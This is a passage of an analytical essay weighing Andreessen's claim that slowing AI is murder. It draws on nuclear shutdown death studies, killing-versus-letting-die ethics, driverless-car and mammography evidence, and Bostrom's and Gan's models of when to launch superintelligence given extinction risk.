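A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japan shut down all its other reactors over the next 14 months, and Germany closed eight of its 17 almost at once. Economists could observe what happened after these shutdowns instead of having to imagine a nuclear industry that was never built.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied Japan in a 2019 working paper. Imported fossil fuels replaced the nuclear power, and electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in the regions that had relied most on reactors. The economists found that where prices rose more, households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 large cities they covered, compared with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. The cities held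 28% of Japan's population, so if people elsewhere reacted in the same way, the national toll was about 4,600. The estimates do not include deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuels.

The German study, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, deals mainly with air pollution. Germany closed ten reactors between 2011 and 2017. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly data for individual power stations to predict how much each would have produced had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost a total of $12 billion a year. In the 2022 version, published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still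 from early deaths. The benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were much smaller.

Both studies are better evidence than Lang's. The closed reactors already existed, so nobody has to guess what they would have cost or whether anyone would have wanted their electricity. The closures were a response to the accident rather than to local changes in demand or fuel prices. The researchers could also check which fuels replaced the lost nuclear power. The Japanese study goes further by measuring deaths directly, whereas the German one calculates them from pollution. In related work, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that official campaigns to save electricity after Japan's shutdown led people to use less air conditioning in summer, and more of them died on very hot days.

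But closing a working reactor differs from not building one, because the owner of an existing plant has already spent most of the money. A new plant has to be weighed against everything else the same billions could buy, including filters for coal plants. The shutdown studies therefore make a strong case against Germany's decision in 2011 and a weaker one against decisions not to build in the 1970s.

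They also do not support Andreessen's prediction in the Huberman interview that coal is "the energy source of the future". Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, yet its coal-fired generation in 2024 was less than half that of 2011, because wind and solar power had grown so much. Coal-fired generation could have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running.

### Why construction stalled

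Regulators or protesters are responsible for deaths from unbuilt plants only if they stopped those plants from being built. In the United States, the collapse in reactor orders began before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In March 1974, 44 American reactors had operating licences, 54 were under construction and utilities had ordered another 109. Utilities later cancelled more than 120 orders, including every one they had placed after 1973.

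Financing problems and slower growth in demand explain much of this. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019), a history on the American Nuclear Society's website, notes that the licensing backlog had cleared by 1974, while utilities faced tougher loan terms and doubts about future demand. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the oil crisis and grew much more slowly afterwards. A thousand large reactors would have produced about 7,900 TWh a year, roughly twice what the country generated in 2000, so most of them would have had no coal power to replace.

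Andreessen blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. He told Huberman that it did not authorise a new plant for 40 years. The actual gap was about 34 years, as the agency approved no new construction between 1978 and 2012. For much of that time it had hardly any applications to consider, and it did allow more than 50 reactors already under way to start operating.

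The stronger charge against regulators is that they made reactors too expensive. Cohen argued that constantly changing safety rules, some of which forced builders to redo finished work, had quadrupled the cost of a plant even after adjusting for inflation. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Regulation may have caused some of these costs. But the researchers also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, and that workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

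In a recent study, Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang argue that public reaction to Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power. They found that the slowdown after 1986 occurred mainly in democracies, where voters and interest groups could pressure governments. They estimate that the resulting air pollution took 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. The American figure is hard to accept in full, because utilities there had ordered no reactors since 1978. The finding about democracies is more persuasive for countries that were still building reactors.

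Weak regulation was one cause of public fear. According to the NRC's history of its predecessor, the AEC put its military and promotional work first, which gradually undermined confidence in its safety programme. A determined government could still build quickly. France began a large programme in 1974, with its state-owned utility ordering standard designs in series, and soon drew most of its electricity from reactors. Even a16z concedes that the reasons for America's failure are complex, and stresses project management and financing as well as policy.

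Cheap gas then undercut a second attempt to build reactors. The economist Lucas Davis argued in 2012 that high construction costs made new American reactors hard to justify even before counting accidents or waste, especially once shale drilling had made gas plentiful. American utilities have completed only two of the reactors they planned in the 2000s, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The NRC had approved them in 2012, so most of the overrun came after the main licensing decision.

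### New reactors since 2025

Governments have now moved toward Andreessen's position. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that aim to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The NRC must decide on applications within 18 months. Nixon proposed the same limit in April 1973, in a message that Atomic Insights reprinted in *Why did Richard Nixon so strongly endorse nuclear energy in April 1973?* Trump also told the agency to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

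In Europe, Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Britain committed in July to building a new plant, Sizewell C, at an estimated cost of £38 billion. Germany has stopped opposing nuclear power in EU negotiations but has not reopened its reactors.

How many lives new reactors save will depend on what they replace. By Kharecha and Hansen's rates, another 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the United States would prevent about 68,000 deaths a year if it displaced coal, 6,500 if it displaced gas, and hardly any if it displaced solar power. Displacing solar is now a realistic possibility. In a reply to the manifesto, the economist Quiggin (2023) pointed out that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as its entire nuclear capacity, although a gigawatt of panels produces far less electricity than a gigawatt of reactors.

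## Replies to the claim that slowing AI is murder

Critics of drug regulation and advocates of nuclear power had death counts that could be debated, but Andreessen gave none for AI. Most of the first people who replied to the manifesto objected to its tone and to how it described its opponents, and did not ask for a death count.

### First reactions

The day after the manifesto appeared, Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* quoted the passage on AI and medicine that leads up to the murder claim. Axios thought Andreessen would have made a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped there. Instead he listed enemies, including risk management, tech ethics, and trust and safety. Axios pointed out that his own firm has a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety.

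Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, quoted the murder charge and asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. In 2023, almost no one was calling for slower AI in medicine. The best-known proposal, an open letter from March of that year, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, which would not have affected software for reading X-rays. Later proposals went further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, which would probably hold back medical uses too.

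404 Media called Andreessen's target a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology as such. People disagree about how to use it, and Andreessen wanted markets alone to decide, which favours venture capitalists. This is a fair complaint about the manifesto, but it doesn't answer the claim that slowing AI is murder, because someone who loves technology can still support a rule that keeps a life-saving product off the market.

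The manifesto also had admirers, among them Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed it with a few reservations. Fortune (2023) reported that the computer scientist Andrew Ng, speaking at a conference that week, told people who wanted to stop AI that it was the solution, not the problem. The same article quoted the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, who also considered himself a techno-optimist but saw no reason for optimists to ignore risks. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, went through the manifesto's roughly 108 statements for his book *On the Edge* (2024) and agreed with 84% of them. He disagreed with Andreessen about accelerating AI despite existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). These positions are compatible, since most technologies can save more lives than they take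 even if one of them might kill everybody.

According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), another group, many of them academics, dismissed the talk of both salvation and doom as hype and wanted action against bias, misinformation and lost jobs. If they were right, slowing AI would cause few deaths because AI would save few lives, though that was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now.

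### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Slowing AI is not murder in the legal sense, because lawmakers who slow it do not intend to kill anyone. American courts sometimes accept extreme recklessness in place of intent, but a lawmaker who delays an AI model for fear of a catastrophe is at least weighing one danger to life against another. The claim could still be right morally if slowing AI were as bad as killing.

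Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to throw him a rope. The philosopher James Rachels disagreed in a 1975 article. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who, for the same motive, watches his cousin drown, and he thought the two equally bad. If killing and letting die are always morally equal, Andreessen need not show that slowing AI kills people rather than lets them die. But then an investor who puts money into video games when a malaria vaccine needs funding could also be accused of murder, and few supporters of the manifesto would accept that.

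Andreessen's side has a better argument, which accepts the distinction between killing and letting die but counts blocking a rescue as killing. Jeff McMahan explored such cases in "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid" (1993). In one, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a net below. An enemy of the jumper pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy has killed the jumper, although the fire and the fall were already under way. But if the firefighter himself moves the net to catch two other people, we would say he let the jumper die. It matters who provided the aid, and whether it was already in place or still needed more work from the person who withdrew it.

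Jessica Flanigan applies similar reasoning to medicines in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). She defends a right to self-medicate and argues that officials who forbid a dying patient to buy an unapproved drug do more than fail to help, because the state uses force to stop a sale that both the patient and the company want. This argument for the murder charge comes closer to succeeding than any other, and it applies most clearly to a drug that already exists and works.

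The comparison does not carry over easily to AI. A company that pauses its own research resembles the firefighter who removes his own net, because the aid it withholds is its own. A government ban is more like the enemy removing the firefighter's net, except that no net is in place. Officials who stop a laboratory from training a model are interfering with something that might lead to a cure after years of further work by other people.

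Blocking a cure that does not exist yet can still be wrong. A government that outlawed all vaccine research would do a terrible wrong, even though nobody could name the future victims or describe the vaccines. Responsibility for blocking a rescue should therefore shrink as the rescue becomes less likely, but not disappear. Consent is a harder problem for the analogy. Flanigan's patient accepts a risk to his own body, and his right to do so does not extend to risking other people's lives. A company that releases a dangerous AI model also endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

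### How many deaths would a slower AI cause?

Driverless cars offer the best chance to test whether delay leads to more deaths, because crashes are easy to count. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, waiting never saved lives over the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million extra American deaths. They assumed that the cars would keep improving and that experience on the road would speed this up.

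In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, analyzed crash data from 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. But Waymo was studying its own cars, and the distance is too short to measure deaths. American drivers kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so they too would be expected to cause less than one death over 56.7 million miles.

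Suppose the cars do prevent 80% of deaths. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars would have done 1% of all driving, a year without them means about 310 more deaths (39,000 × 0.01 × 0.8). If they would have done half, it means about 15,600. For many years, the loss would be limited more by how many cars companies can build and run than by how safe each one is.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist, applied Andreessen's claim to California's regulators and Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits, and officials accused the company of withholding video of the accident. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a driver by then. Human drivers would be expected to kill 0.06 people over that distance, so the suspension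 itself probably killed nobody. It could still have led to deaths later by slowing the whole industry, but Waymo kept expanding even after General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. One badly handled accident delayed Cruise more than any test regulators had required beforehand, and the RAND model included crashes but not the public's reaction to them.

In medicine, there are more steps between using AI and saving lives. The best evidence on AI in cancer screening comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI to read mammograms detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

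The trial did not measure deaths. Earlier detection saves some women, but other tumours would have been curable later or would never have become dangerous. The software probably does good, but nobody can yet say how many deaths a year's delay to it would cause. It was already on sale in Europe when the first women joined the trial in 2021, and the main results came out almost five years later. A pause on the largest AI models would not have changed those dates.

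### Direction as well as speed

Meyer's question about the lives AI could end concerns H, the term in the sum for deaths that a delay avoids. The most sympathetic critic to take it up was Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He accepts much of the lost-benefit argument and thinks that delaying technology in general by even a decade would forgo immense benefits. He cites a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the world wars and the Great Leap Forward are dips in an enormous rise.

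But he thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. Some technologies make the world better far more reliably than others, and some protect people from harm that others cause. He does not expect profit-seeking to select the right ones. He calls his alternative "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants faster work on protections, such as those against disease and cyberattacks, and thinks AI differs enough from earlier technologies to deserve special care.

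This changes the calculation, because a government can reduce H by speeding up defences without slowing anything else. It also makes "deceleration" too crude a word, since the same policy might slow one kind of AI and speed up another. Andreessen's side could reply that nobody can sort technologies so neatly in advance. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Buterin's approach works best when a technology's protective use is fairly separate from harmful ones, as with vaccines or air filters. It is less help in deciding whether to release a more capable general model.

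### Bostrom's two calculations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has quantified both sides of the problem. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like the most extreme lost-benefit argument anyone has made. If humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible would therefore seem obliged to hurry.

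Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that safety should nearly always come before speed. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years is 1% of one billion. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth at least that much delay.

The result depends on counting people who might never be born. On a person-affecting view, only the good of people who exist or will exist anyway counts. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out that balance for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

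In his simplest model, people today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and at that constant rate a person would live about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it then gives a longer life on average than never launching it if

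**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the assumed gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, and few people propose never. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. With m₀ as the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ as the rate after it (1/1,400) and r as the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, average lifespan is longest if developers

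**launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

If safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, r is 0.051 and the launch point is 0.0243 ÷ 0.076, or 32%. Starting from a 50% risk of extinction, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waiting is pointless if safety research barely works and soon unnecessary if it works very well, so the longest waits lie in between.

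These waits are too short because the model assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. Using the actual death rate lowers the launch point in the 5% case from 32% to about 12%. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so the right launch point is between the two, but the best wait is clearly longer than 8.8 years.

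In Bostrom's fuller models, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, and so should those unwilling to risk the years they have for a chance of many more. A better quality of life after launch favours launching sooner. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also favours launching sooner, because the old and the sick have less time to wait.

The most important change is to the timing of safety research, which Bostrom expects to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. They can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor,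 slow to berth". If developers can also test the system, they should base the length of the pause on the results.

In these scenarios, a pause before deployment slows AI but saves lives on average, so Bostrom's analysis is far from a defence of Andreessen's claim. Bostrom also doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to spread. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In practice, a pause could come too early, drive research into military programmes or become a permanent ban. He is least worried about a leading company pausing for as long as its lead allows, though such leads now last only months.

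The case for slowing AI depends on how much a delay improves safety, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats this as the central unknown. Gan, an economist, models a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, at most a year late. He bases his figure of a 75% risk of losing control of AI at full speed on a forecasting group's judgments. Under the delayed plan, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 8% assumes that safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet its targets.

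Gan does not convert these results into lives, but a rough comparison is possible. A one-year delay would lead to at most 62 million additional deaths, even if superintelligence would have ended all deaths from its first day. If one in ten losses of control killed everyone, cutting the risk of losing control by 67 percentage points would save about 550 million people on average. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if the true reduction were only a fifth as large.

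### Objections to Bostrom's 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that it measures lifespan and well-being while largely ignoring what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom says he is only exploring one ethical view, which Häggström regards as a way of avoiding responsibility for where the argument leads.

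In an online forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom told critics with similar complaints that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible ethics and therefore worth working out separately, as he had done for the opposite view in 2003. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the far future. That is true, but, as one critic answered, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

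Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. One can reply that the 62 million people who die each year did not agree to wait either. This reply works only if leaving people to die of old age is morally equivalent to exposing them to a new danger, which most people deny.

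Another forum critic made the same point using Bostrom's own arithmetic. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth as much as the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous. Bostrom answered that 97% is the level of risk at which average lifespan stops rising, not the level that is acceptable. He also said that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. That distinction is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's charge, because if it helps excuse developers who risk everyone's life, it must also help excuse a company that holds back its own AI and lets people die of diseases they already had.
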